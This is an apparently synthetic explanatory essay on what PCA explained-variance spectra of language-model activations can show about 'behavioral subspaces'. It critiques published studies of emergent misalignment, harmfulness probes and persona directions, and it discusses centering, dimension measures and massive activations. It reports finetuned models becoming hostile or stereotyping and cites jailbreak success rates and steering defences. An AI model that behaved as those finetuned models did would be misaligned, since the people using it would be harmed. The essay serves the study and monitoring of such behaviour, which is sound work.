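# What explained-variance spectra of activations can and cannot show about behavioral subspaces

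## How an explained-variance spectrum is computed and what it measures

A language model represents each token of text (a word or part of a word) as a long vector of numbers, which it updates at each layer. To study how a model represents some behavior, researchers often collect many of these vectors and examine how many directions they spread across. The standard tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. The explained-variance spectrum lists each direction's share of the total variance, in decreasing order.

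Researchers now use such spectra as evidence about AI safety. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained a small model to give racist stereotypes as answers to questions about photographs of faces. They found that about ten principal components held 60–70% of the variance of its activations, and they concluded that the harmful behavior occupies a low-dimensional subspace. If true, this would be useful, because a handful of directions is easier to monitor, and perhaps to remove, than a few thousand. But activations also concentrate in a few directions on harmless text, so the percentage means little unless it is compared with the result of the same calculation when the behavior is absent. The right comparison depends on the exact claim and on how the calculation transforms the data.

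### Activations, finetuning and steering

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this vector at a given layer as the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything that the components up to that layer have added. These components include attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which transform each token's vector separately. Here, an activation is the residual-stream vector of one token at one layer. The architecture fixes its length *d*, typically a few thousand numbers. PCA starts from an *N*-by-*d* matrix whose rows are *N* activations.

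Finetuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Much of it uses low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the original weights and train only a small addition to each chosen weight matrix. This addition is the product of two thin matrices, and their shared inner size is the adapter's rank. Gulati and Raval varied the rank from 8 to 256. The rank limits how many dimensions the change to a single weight matrix can have, and it differs from any dimension measured on activations. Steering leaves the weights alone and adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model generates text, to push its output toward or away from some behavior.

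Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after finetuning on narrowly harmful data. In the best-known case, models finetuned only to write insecure code also expressed hostility to humans and gave malicious life advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured, before finetuning, how far each test prompt's activation was from those of the training prompts. The farther away it was, the less finetuning affected the model's answer.

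### From a matrix to a spectrum

The calculation has five steps.

1. Choose the texts, the layer and the token positions, and stack the resulting *N* activations as the rows of a matrix $X$.
2. Average the rows to get the mean activation $\bar{x}$, and subtract it from every row. This is centering.
3. Take the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the centered matrix, $X_c = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in activation space. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$, which measure how far the rows extend along each direction.
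4. Square the singular values. Divided by $N-1$, each square is the variance of the activations along its direction, and also an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of their covariance matrix.
5. Divide each square by the sum of them all, which gives the shares $p_i = \sigma_i^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$.

An older method builds the *d*-by-*d* covariance matrix and finds its eigenvectors. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (Kim and You, 2023) shows that the two methods agree on centered data, and that SVD without centering (step 2) is in general not PCA.

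The first step can be done in different ways. Gulati and Raval took one activation per prompt, at the last token. *PluriHarms*, a benchmark of human judgments about harm (discussed below), averages over all the tokens of a prompt. These choices produce different clouds of points, which need not have the same spectrum.

In *Principal component analysis*, for example, Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) applied PCA to nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth. The first component explained 78.8% of the variance and the second 16.7%. All nine measurements had the same sign in the first component, so Jolliffe and Cadima interpreted it as overall size; the second contrasted length with height and width. This interpretation relied on the weights and on knowledge of teeth, because the 78.8% alone would fit any dominant source of variation. They describe the main uses of PCA as descriptive rather than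 inferential, and that applies even more to activations, whose coordinates have no names.

Step 5 also removes the scale, because it divides by the total variance. A tight cloud and a wide one can therefore have identical spectra. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for metaphors on twelve topics and turned each response into an embedding, a single vector that summarizes the whole text. Measured by total variance within each model, "time" was the least varied topic, because most responses compared time to a river. But on two counts of how many directions the variance occupied, "time" ranked second-highest and highest, because the small variance that remained was spread over many directions. Responses can therefore be nearly uniform without being low-dimensional, and a spectrum cannot show how large an effect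 is.

Sample size also limits the number of components, because *N* rows span at most *N* − 1 directions after centering. Jolliffe and Cadima mention a genomics dataset with 59 samples and 21,225 variables, where 58 components explain all the variance regardless of the biology. Similarly, 150 prompts with one activation vector of length 4,000 per prompt yield at most 149 components. Null models, which describe data without the claimed structure, can be used to estimate how far below this limit the count would fall by chance alone.

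### What skipping the centering does

Centering looks like housekeeping, but leaving it out can produce a "low-dimensional" result by itself. The uncentered matrix satisfies

$$X^\top X = X_c^\top X_c + N\,\bar{x}\bar{x}^\top,$$

so its spectrum mixes the spread of the activations around their mean with the distance of that mean from zero. Suppose the mean has squared norm 300 and the total variance is 100, spread evenly over 100 directions. With centering, every component holds 1% and the top ten hold 10%. Without it the total becomes 400, and the direction of the mean takes 301 of that, or about 75%. The top ten components now hold 77.5%. The cloud has not changed shape at all; it is as round as before.

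Kim and You describe the first singular value as absorbing the mean in this way, and real data can have means this large. Schaeffer and colleagues scaled their embeddings to length one, so the squared norm of the mean and the total variance add up to 1. The total variance was about 0.34 under the plain prompt. An uncentered calculation would therefore put at least 66% of the total sum of squares in the first component, whereas the first two centered components together held 25–41% of the variance. Schaeffer and colleagues computed their dimension counts on centered data for this reason.

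Transformer researchers differ on whether to subtract the mean from activations before applying the SVD. Gulati and Raval's published equations do not subtract it. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) also uses the uncentered matrix of a text's token activations. This suits its study of massive activations, which are extremely large values at a few tokens, because a single one can produce a dominant singular value. An uncentered decomposition is legitimate, but its percentages are shares of squared length, and calling them "variance explained" is a mistake.

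Failing to center the data (step 2) is easy to miss because the directions can come out much the same either way. Jolliffe and Cadima note that centered and uncentered components are often very similar, particularly when the mean is large. Kim and You ran both versions on a standard dataset of iris flowers, and the two scatterplots looked alike after alignment, although most points had moved somewhat. Researchers may be able to skip centering if they only want a picture, but not if they want to report a percentage.

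Centering has its own cost. It deletes whatever is constant across the sample, including any fixed offset that a behavior adds to every activation.

### Counting dimensions

A spectrum is a list of numbers, and "the dimension" is a summary of that list. Several summaries are in use.

The threshold rank is the number of components needed to reach a stated share of the variance. Jolliffe and Cadima call 70% a common, "if subjective", cut-off, and the rank depends a good deal on the cut-off chosen. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 42 components explained 64% of the variance in Qwen3-4B's activations on the benchmark's prompts, and 119 explained 95%.

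Other measures avoid a cut-off. Del Giudice (2020) gives the idea behind them: find the number of perpendicular dimensions, all with equal variance, that would be equivalent to the uneven set at hand. The answer need not be a whole number. The participation ratio does this with squares,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2},$$

and the entropy-based effective rank does it with the Shannon entropy of the shares,

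$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

The participation ratio and the effective rank both equal 1 when a single direction carries all the variance and *K* when *K* directions share it equally. In between they differ, and *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) proves that the participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank. This is because the participation ratio squares each direction's share of the variance, which nearly removes small shares from the sum, while a long tail of small shares still affects the entropy used in the effective rank.

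If a spectrum has one eigenvalue of 90 and ten eigenvalues of 1, the eigenvalues sum to 100, so the first component explains 90% of the variance and each of the other ten explains 1%.

| Measure | Dimension |
|---|---|
| Components for 90% of variance | 1 |
| Components for 95% of variance | 6 |
| Components for 99% of variance | 10 |
| Rank (all nonzero eigenvalues) | 11 |
| Participation ratio | about 1.2 |
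| Entropy-based effective rank | about 1.7 |

All six lines describe the same data. A writer could report 1.2 to make the cloud look simple or 10 to make it look complex, and both numbers would be calculated correctly.

Papers sometimes compute a measure differently under the same name. *The Effective Rank*, by Roy and Vetterli, introduced the entropy-based version and takes the entropy over the singular values. Schaeffer and colleagues credit them with the measure but take the entropy over the eigenvalues, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values. On the example above, the original definition gives about 6.5 instead of 1.7.

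These measures can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. Threshold rank is useful for compressing the data with a known loss, and the participation ratio is useful for finding how many directions dominate. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, has an example where the signals between two brain areas formally occupy ten dimensions while the effective number is close to two. Both figures are useful, but it is a problem when a paper reports one number as *the* dimension of a behavior.

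### Three meanings of "behavioral subspace"

A subspace is a set of directions together with all their combinations. Researchers who say that a behavior occupies a subspace may mean any of three things.

"Behavioral subspace" may mean the directions in which activations vary while the behavior occurs. Gulati and Raval obtained ten components of this kind by decomposing the finetuned model's activations on misaligned responses.

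A behavioral subspace may mean the directions that distinguish a behavior from its absence. For example, *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) defines a harm direction as the average activation over harmful responses minus the average over harmless ones, rescaled to length one.

A "behavioral subspace" can also mean the directions whose change alters the behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a small set of directions from the activations during finetuning prevented broad misalignment, and injecting them into the original model produced misalignment in proportion to the amount injected. Recorded activations alone cannot provide this evidence, however many are collected, because it requires intervening on the model.

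A similar division exists in the wider literature on linear representations, the idea that models encode concepts as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe how Park and co-workers separated three claims about a concept such as grammatical gender: that all its contrasting pairs (king and queen, say) share a subspace, that a linear classifier can detect it in the activations, and that adding a vector can change it. Park and co-workers proved that the three can coincide under a suitable way of measuring angles. As Lee and colleagues point out, the proof covers only the model's final layer. Most work on harmful behavior uses the middle layers, so the proof does not justify treating every behavioral subspace as all three at once. Park's shared subspace is also built from pairs that differ in the concept, while a raw spectrum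 is computed from one model's activations on some set of texts, with no such contrast built in.

A raw spectrum describes only the directions in which activations vary, and these can miss the behavior completely. In the earlier spectrum of 90 and ten 1s, suppose the large direction tracks the topic of the prompt, and harmful responses differ from harmless ones by a shift of 4 units along one of the small directions, where the standard deviation is 1. In a sample of harmful responses alone, every activation carries the shift, so centering removes it and the spectrum is the same as it would be without the shift. Mixing in an equal number of harmless responses helps only a little. The shift then adds 4 to that direction's variance, bringing it to 5 out of a total of 104, or under 5%. Yet a cut-off halfway between the two groups along that direction would sort about 98% of the responses correctly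 if the scatter is Gaussian. The top component would track topic in both samples, and a paper could truthfully report that one direction explained about 90% of the variance of harmful activations.

In real activations, a behavior sometimes does dominate the variance. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit of vision-language models, uses the top four principal components of pooled activations as one of its methods for locating a harmful combination of inputs. It computes them without labels and states that PCA recovers the combination "only insofar as the combination is a high-variance feature of the representation".

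## Published claims of low-dimensional behavior and what each one decomposed

Gulati and Raval's ten components can describe a harmful behavior only if misalignment is a high-variance feature. They used Gemma3-4B, a small Google model that takes images and text, and a stereotyping dataset of about 1,800 image-text pairs. One question about an older woman is whether she believes in witchcraft instead of medicine. They finetuned the model on 1,500 of these pairs, once for each adapter rank, with adapters on every linear layer of its vision and language parts.

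Gulati and Raval then tested the models on material unrelated to the training data: 150 text prompts on general topics and 250 questions about everyday photographs. Another model rated the answers for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 100, and each prompt received the score of the worst of its three answers. On the photograph questions, the original model scored 1.37, while the finetuned models scored 39.12 at rank 8, 70.71 at rank 128 and 71.38 at rank 256. The paper reports the same figure, 39.12 ± 1.51, for the rank 8 model and for another model trained at rank 128 on data that was only 10% harmful, so one of the two may be a copying error.

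### What went into the ten components

Gulati and Raval asked how many dimensions misalignment occupies because the answer matters for monitoring and repair. They argue that removing misalignment spread over many dimensions could disrupt everything else the model represents, but that if it occupies only a few directions, deleting them might restore safe behavior without full retraining.

They recorded activations on the evaluation prompts from both the original and the finetuned model. This gave two matrices with matching rows, $H^{\text{base}}$ and $H^{\text{ft}}$, but they applied the SVD only to $H^{\text{ft}}$. They chose ten components because the cumulative variance curve bent at roughly that point.

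This calculation does not use $H^{\text{base}}$. Factors such as topic, length or format make the original model's activations vary from prompt to prompt. They presumably make the finetuned model's activations vary too, and all of that variation counts toward the ten components. Subtracting one matrix from the other would have removed much of the shared variation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) applies PCA to such differences.

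The equations do not center the activations, but the code may have centered them, since common PCA software does so by default. If it did not, the 60–70% would also include the length of the mean activation.

It is also unclear what the rows are. Gulati and Raval define them as activations at the final token of each prompt, but they introduce the decomposition as one of activations "corresponding to the misaligned responses". If the rows come from the end of the prompt, they were recorded before the model began its response, and some of the prompts may have received harmless answers.

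The number of rows is also uncertain. With one row per prompt, there would be 150, 250 or at most 400 rows, but the main figure's caption gives 2,560 samples without explanation. Even one row for each of three answers per prompt would give at most 1,200. Gemma3-4B's activation vectors are 2,560 numbers long, so the caption may state the number of columns by mistake, though this is a guess. The row count matters because noise alone puts a larger share of the variance into ten components with 250 rows than with 2,560.

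The appendix adds spectra for two language layers (20 and 32, of 34) and two layers of the vision tower, the part of the model that encodes images. It has no spectrum for the original model or for a harmless finetune. The vision spectra are the most concentrated, with most of the variance in fewer than five components, compared with 10–15 in the language layers. Gulati and Raval call these "vision misalignment subspaces". But the vision tower encodes the photograph before the language model begins its answer, so its activations depend only on the photograph and the finetuned weights. Finetuning could have changed how the tower encodes images, but a simpler explanation is that everyday photographs differ mainly along a few directions. In that case, the vision tower would give the same kind of spectrum without any harmful training.

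### A spectrum that stayed put while the behavior grew

Gulati and Raval found the same concentration "regardless of fine-tuning rank" and took this as further evidence that the harmful behavior is low-dimensional. The result does show that the spread of the activations did not simply grow with the size of the adapter, which increased 32-fold. But misalignment scores rose from 39 to 71 over the same range of ranks, and the spectrum would also have stayed the same if ordinary variation between prompts dominated it.

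The reported range is too coarse to rule out a harmful subspace either. For example, ordinary variation could have a total variance of 100, with 60 of it in ten directions, and misalignment could add variance only within those ten.

| Variance added by misalignment | Share held by the ten directions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 30 | 69% |

Tripling the harmful variance moves the share by about five points, and all three cases fit a report of 60–70%.

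The study could have run a better check with the models and prompts it already had. The finetuned rank-8 model barely misbehaved on the text-only prompts, where it scored 1.19. If ten components also held 60–70% of its variance on those prompts, the figure could not be a sign of misalignment. The study could also have run this test on the original model's activations, which it had already recorded in $H^{\text{base}}$.

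Gulati and Raval also tested an intervention, and they present the low dimension as a reason to try it. They averaged the row-by-row difference between $H^{\text{ft}}$ and $H^{\text{base}}$ to get the mean shift, then subtracted a multiple of it from the rank-128 model's activations during generation. The best steering setting, at layer 20, lowered the score from 70.71 to 50.36, about 29% of the way back to the original model. The same multiple at layer 25 left the score at 69.09, probably because such strong steering made the answers less coherent. Steering in the opposite direction at layer 20 raised the score to 79.17. An extra round of finetuning on about 2,000 harmless examples lowered the score to 40.79, more than any of the steering did.

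The mean shift therefore seems to affect the behavior, but Gulati and Raval did not test the ten components by removing them or steering along them. The mean shift need not lie in the span of those components, because it is an average difference between two models, while the components come from the activations of one. Deleting the components would also be a risky way to fix the behavior, because the evaluation prompts are ordinary questions, and the directions that hold most of the variance on such questions probably carry much of what distinguishes one question from another.

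### Classifier weights

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, reported a "harmfulness subspace" with an even lower dimension, a threshold rank of 1. They computed this rank from a matrix whose rows are the weights of linear probes, not activations. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies an activation by a learned weight vector and decides from the result.

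Shah and colleagues trained one probe for each of 55 kinds of harmful question, including employment scams, weapons and racial hate. Each probe learned to tell ten harmful questions from ten prompts in Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The activations came from the attention output of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the probes did slightly better than in the residual stream. Shah and colleagues then stacked the 55 weight vectors and applied the SVD, again with no centering in the equations. One component was enough to reach the 95% cut-off at every layer except the second-to-last. On a second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, one component was enough only at lower cut-offs.

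A threshold rank of 1 means that the 55 probes learned nearly the same vector. Write each weight vector as $w_k = m + e_k$, where $m$ is the average over all the probes and $e_k$ is what is particular to probe $k$. Without centering, the first component holds at least

$$\frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2 + \frac{1}{55}\sum_k \|e_k\|^2}$$

of the total. If the common part $m$ accounts for 95% of the squared length, the threshold rank is 1 however the individual parts are arranged. They could even spread evenly over 54 directions, and then the same calculation on centered weights would give a threshold rank of 52.

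The way the probes were trained is a reason to expect a large common part. Each probe had to separate questions in one dataset from instructions in another, so it could use any difference between the two, including differences of style that have nothing to do with harm. Training 55 more probes to separate harmless questions about different subjects from Alpaca instructions would show how much of the agreement comes from this set-up. Shah and colleagues report no such comparison.

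Shah and colleagues' other results give some reason to suspect the set-up. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data from the same datasets, but only 65% on other datasets. When the weight vectors were clustered, the clusters matched the dataset's broader categories of harm no better than chance, so although the probes had something in common, their differences did not correspond to the kind of harm.

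A further experiment by Shah and colleagues counts against the idea that harmfulness itself is one-dimensional. They removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Mean accuracy fell only from about 90% to 87%. The new probes also largely agreed with one another, although the cut-off had to drop to 84% before one component sufficed at every layer. Plenty of information that separates the harmful questions from the harmless prompts therefore lies outside the first set of directions, and the low rank describes only the solutions that training found.

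Unlike Gulati and Raval, Shah and colleagues tested the directions from their decomposition. Removing all 55 directions from Llama's activations barely changed its behavior, with the share of safe answers to 100 harmful requests going from 89% to 91%. Steering along the dominant direction had a much larger effect and, when strong enough, eliminated unsafe answers to those requests. It also cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated method for writing jailbreak prompts, from 94% to 50%. On Qwen, AutoDAN succeeded every time with or without steering. The steering results are evidence that the direction matters to Llama's behavior, regardless of how many components the weight vectors needed.

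### Averages over many responses

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) make the more modest claim that the space of personas a chat model can play is "fairly low-dimensional". With help from another language model, they listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. For each role, they combined five system prompts (instructions that set up a conversation) with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses. They kept the responses in which the model fully or partly took on the role, and averaged the residual-stream activations over all the response tokens to get a role vector. They averaged full and partial role-play separately, so some roles produced two vectors.

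PCA on the role vectors, after subtracting their mean, took 4 components to reach 70% of the variance for Gemma 2 27B (448 vectors), 8 for Qwen 3 32B (463) and 19 for Llama 3.3 70B (377). A similar analysis of 240 character traits took 4 to 7.

Averaging responses before PCA changes what the spectrum can show. Suppose wording contributes a variance of 1,000 to single responses and the role contributes 100, so the role accounts for 9% of the variance. If each role vector averages 1,000 independent responses, the variance from wording falls to 1 and the role accounts for 99%. The effect of the questions mostly disappears too, because every role was asked the same 240 questions and centering removes what the averages have in common. This design is sensible for studying personas because it isolates the differences among roles, but the 70% is a share of those differences only.

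Lu and colleagues also measured the persona components on 18,777 ordinary assistant responses from a public chat dataset. The components explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in these responses, depending on the model. They suggest that the remainder reflects the responses' content and syntax. Some of the 19–34% may not reflect persona either, because directions that separate roles could overlap with the few directions in which activations vary on any text. A useful comparison would be the share of variance explained by the same number of top components computed from the chat data itself.

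Gulati and Raval's matrix was not averaged in this way, so it still contains variance from content and syntax. The models and prompts differ, so the figure from the chat result can't be applied directly to their model. Still, if components chosen to capture persona explain at most a third of the variance in ordinary responses, ten components that explain 60–70% of the variance in another model's activations are unlikely to be mostly about misalignment.

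Lu and colleagues also compared models, which Gulati and Raval could have done but did not. They ran the role-playing text through the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which had no chat training, and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat version (1 means identical directions). They concluded that the main persona directions probably predate chat training. An analysis of the chat version alone could easily have led readers to think that chat training created them.

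Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list of roles is probably incomplete, but they take the low dimensionality as a sign that they captured the important parts. A list of overly similar roles would also give low dimensionality, so some doubt remains about how many dimensions personas have in general.

The interventions used the Assistant Axis rather than a PCA direction. This axis is the model's average activation when it behaves normally minus the average over the fully played roles. It was similar to the first principal component (cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer), but the paper recommends the subtraction for other models because their first component may not match this axis. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more willing to take on other identities.

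### The claims side by side

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* comes closer to isolating a behavior before the decomposition. Its matrix holds differences between the activations for the same response after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Since the response tokens are identical, most of the variation in content cancels. The method is set to keep the top four directions in each subject area, so four is not a measured dimension. The paper compares the resulting subspaces with random ones and with style and topic subspaces built the same way.

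| Source and claim | Matrix decomposed | Centering | Sample size | Baseline reported | What the matrix can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulati and Raval: misalignment occupies about ten dimensions | Finetuned model's final-token activations | None in the equations | 2,560 stated; evaluation sets of 150 and 250 | None | This model's activations on these prompts vary mainly in a few directions |
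| Shah and colleagues: the harmfulness subspace has threshold rank 1 | Weight vectors of linear probes | None in the equations | 55 probes | None for the spectrum | The probes learned nearly the same direction |
| Lu and colleagues: persona space is fairly low-dimensional | Activations averaged by role | Mean role vector subtracted | 377–463 role vectors | Base version of one model; share of variance on ordinary chat | Average differences among these roles lie mostly in 4–19 directions |
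| *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*: four subject areas share a low-rank persona subspace | Paired activation differences on identical responses | Each row is already a difference | 12 pairs of descriptions per type of contrast | Random, style and topic subspaces | Reckless and careful framings differ in similar directions across subject areas |

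## Why transformer activations concentrate variance on any text

Activations on encyclopedia articles can have a more concentrated spectrum than the one Gulati and Raval took as a sign of a harmful subspace. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) recorded activations from the middle layers of ten public models on Wikipedia text and found that, after centering, the first principal component held about 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

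This unequal spread over directions is called anisotropy, and in transformers it has three sources. The activations may all share a large common part, which puts their mean far from zero. A few coordinates may take much larger values than the others. Or a few tokens, often just the first one in a text, may have enormous activations. These sources affect a spectrum differently, because centering removes a common part completely but does almost nothing about a few tokens with enormous activations.

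### Similar directions and outsized coordinates

Researchers first noticed anisotropy through cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Ethayarajh reported in 2019 that the activations of randomly chosen words had high cosine similarity, close to 1 in the last layer of GPT-2.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the similarity to individual coordinates. Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, so they calculated how much each of a model's 768 coordinates added to the average over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In the later layers of all four transformers they tested, between one and five coordinates, which they called rogue dimensions, dominated this average. In two late layers of the 2019 model XLNet, a single coordinate supplied about 99% of it. In Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each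 word one fixed vector, no coordinate supplied more than about 11%.

In XLNet's final layer, the top coordinate had a mean of 180, while the other 767 had a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.77. If each of the 767 has about that spread, together they add roughly 460 to the average squared length of an activation. The top coordinate adds at least 32,400, or about 99% of the total, so an uncentered decomposition would find essentially one direction. Centering subtracts the mean of 180, leaving only the coordinate's variation from token to token.

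A large coordinate can be nearly constant, raising every cosine similarity while adding almost no variance. Timkey and van Schijndel checked for this by deleting the top coordinate and recomputing the similarities. In XLNet's final layer, the new similarities accounted for under 3% of the variation in the old ones, so the deleted coordinate had largely determined the differences between pairs of tokens as well as their average similarity. The rogue dimensions also correlated strongly with a token's position in the text and with punctuation.

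In newer models, average similarity and concentrated variance can differ widely. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured both in 21 base models, using the same sentences in ten languages. These are their results for six of the models, each at one layer.

| Model | Mean cosine similarity of random pairs | Components for 98% of variance |
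|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |

Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B have the same mean similarity, but Qwen needs 2 components and OPT needs 3,477. OPT's activations share a large common part, but the variance around it spreads over thousands of directions. Evidence that a model's activations lie in a "narrow cone" is therefore not evidence that their centered spectrum is concentrated.

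Holmström and colleagues also found that the number of components can fall sharply after harmless training. After ordinary instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, a block of ten layers in BLOOM-560M had very few effective dimensions, and the number of components at the layer they report fell to 2. A researcher who saw such a drop after harmful finetuning could easily mistake it for an effect of the harmful content.

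### Why one large token dominates a spectrum

In 2024, Sun and co-workers described massive activations, which are single values in the residual stream that are a thousand to a million times larger than typical ones. According to a summary of this work by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, these values appear mainly at delimiters and special tokens, especially the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token that many models place before every text, and they hardly depend on the text's content.

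Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one such token forces a dominant singular value. Let the rows of the matrix $X$ be the activations $x_0, x_1, \dots$ of a single text, where $x_0$ belongs to the first token. Write $M = \|x_0\|^2$ for its squared norm and $R$ for the sum of the squared norms of all the other tokens. Let $\theta_i$ be the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$, and define

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \neq 0} \|x_i\|^2 \cos^2\theta_i,$$

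which lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the other tokens line up with the first. The theorem states that

$$\sigma_1^2 \geq M + \alpha R.$$

The proof is short. The square of the largest singular value is the most that the rows' squared projections onto any single direction can add up to. Take the direction of $x_0$. The first token contributes $M$, and each other token contributes $\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i$, which together make $\alpha R$. The best direction does at least as well as this one. Dividing by the total, $M + R$, gives a bound on the first component's share:

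$$p_1 \geq \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R} \geq \frac{M}{M+R}.$$

Suppose a text has a first token of norm 100 followed by 99 tokens of norm 1. Then $M = 10{,}000$ and $R = 99$, so the top share is at least 10,000/10,099, or 99.0%. This holds whatever directions the other 99 tokens point in, even if they are all at right angles to one another and each would hold about 1% of the total without the first token.

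The theorem is about uncentered matrices, but centering barely reduces the concentration. In the same example, with all 100 tokens at right angles to each other, the outlier moves the mean only a hundredth of the way toward itself. Subtracting the mean multiplies both the first token's contribution and the total by 0.99, so the first token's share stays at 99.0%.

A slightly more general calculation shows when massive activations will appear in a centered spectrum. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the rows has a massive value $m$ along one fixed direction, the remaining rows have a value near zero there, and the variance in all other directions totals $V$. The share of the fixed direction is

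$$\frac{f(1-f)\,m^2}{f(1-f)\,m^2 + V}.$$

With $f = 0.01$, $m = 100$ and $V = 1$, the share is 99%. It is zero if no row is massive, and also if every row is, because centering removes a value that all rows have in common. Whether the effect appears therefore depends on which tokens are selected.

Text length matters for the same reason. Delisle and Tan measured Pythia-160M, a small research model, on passages of three lengths. The first component held 88% of the variance with 128-token passages, 67% with 512 tokens and 33% with about 2,000. The ratio of its variance to all the other variance fell from 7.1 to 2.0 to 0.49, roughly a factor of four each time passage length quadrupled. The formula predicts this if each passage contains about the same number of massive tokens. Spectra from the same model and layer can therefore differ a great deal if the prompts have different lengths.

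### How massive activations arise

In LLaMA3 8B, the first layer's MLP block writes a massive value into the BOS token. To test whether massive activations cause the concentration, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted only that block's contribution to the BOS token. The token's norm, normally a hundred or more times that of other tokens, then stayed within a factor of two of theirs. They measured concentration with the entropy of the uncentered spectrum, which is zero when one direction accounts for the whole spectrum. This entropy normally drops to 0.02 in the middle layers, but after the deletion it stayed at 0.4–0.5.

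The deletion also removed the model's attention sinks, which are attention heads that direct much of their attention to an uninformative token, usually the first. Before the deletion, 85–100% of heads gave the BOS token at least 30% of their attention, and afterwards none did. One interpretation is that when a head has no useful contribution to make, its attention must still go somewhere, and the massive activation marks the token that receives it.

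Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in more than one stage, so the compression disappeared only when Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed every stage. In some models, the attention sinks remained after the compression disappeared. The theorem assumes a single token with massive activations, but several such tokens would still add only a few large directions.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the process inside one layer of Qwen3-4B, which has no BOS token, so its first token can be any word. Before layer 7, the first token's activation looks like those of the other tokens. In layer 7, a normalization step rescales each activation and multiplies its coordinates by learned weights, which amplifies the first token's activation much more than the rest. The MLP block then amplifies it further, until its values are hundreds of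 times larger than in the layer before. Shi and colleagues report such a layer in every model family they examined. However, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to remove several stages in two models, which suggests that a single layer is not always the full explanation.

Shi and colleagues also found that the massive token's activation has nearly the same direction and length for completely different inputs. The outliers therefore form a single principal component. If the activation pointed in a different direction for each of 500 texts, the spectrum would have hundreds of large components.

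Removing massive activations by design has proved difficult. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel for the answer. The massive activation formed again inside that channel, at the start token, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made it larger. The paper treats this as evidence that the massive activation has a function.

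Anisotropy more broadly has no agreed cause. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews proposals that include the training objective, the uneven frequency of words and the attention mechanism. It also reports experiments in which training gradients were unusually large along directions taken from the activations, compared with an equal number of control directions. These larger gradients could make an early imbalance grow during training.

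### Spectra of trained and untrained models

Training produces most of the concentration. Delisle and Tan compared the first component's share of the variance in Pythia-160M with its share in three copies that had the same architecture but random weights, using the same Wikipedia articles for all four models.

| Activations | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 5.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
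| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.2–4.9% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layer 4 | 93.3% | 3.8–4.6% |
| Layer 8 | 87.3% | 4.1–4.5% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 4.0–4.5% |
| After the final normalization | 6.0% | 3.9–4.1% |

At layer 4, the trained model's share is more than twenty times that of the untrained copies. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the pattern appears in Pythia 410M and 6.9B around training step 1,000 of 143,000 and then persists.

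Variance is unevenly spread even in the activations of the untrained copies. Pythia-160M has 768 coordinates, so equal variance in every direction would give each component 0.13%, and the first component has about thirty times that. Some of this concentration probably comes from the text rather than from training, because common words recur and a random network still gives each word the same starting vector every time.

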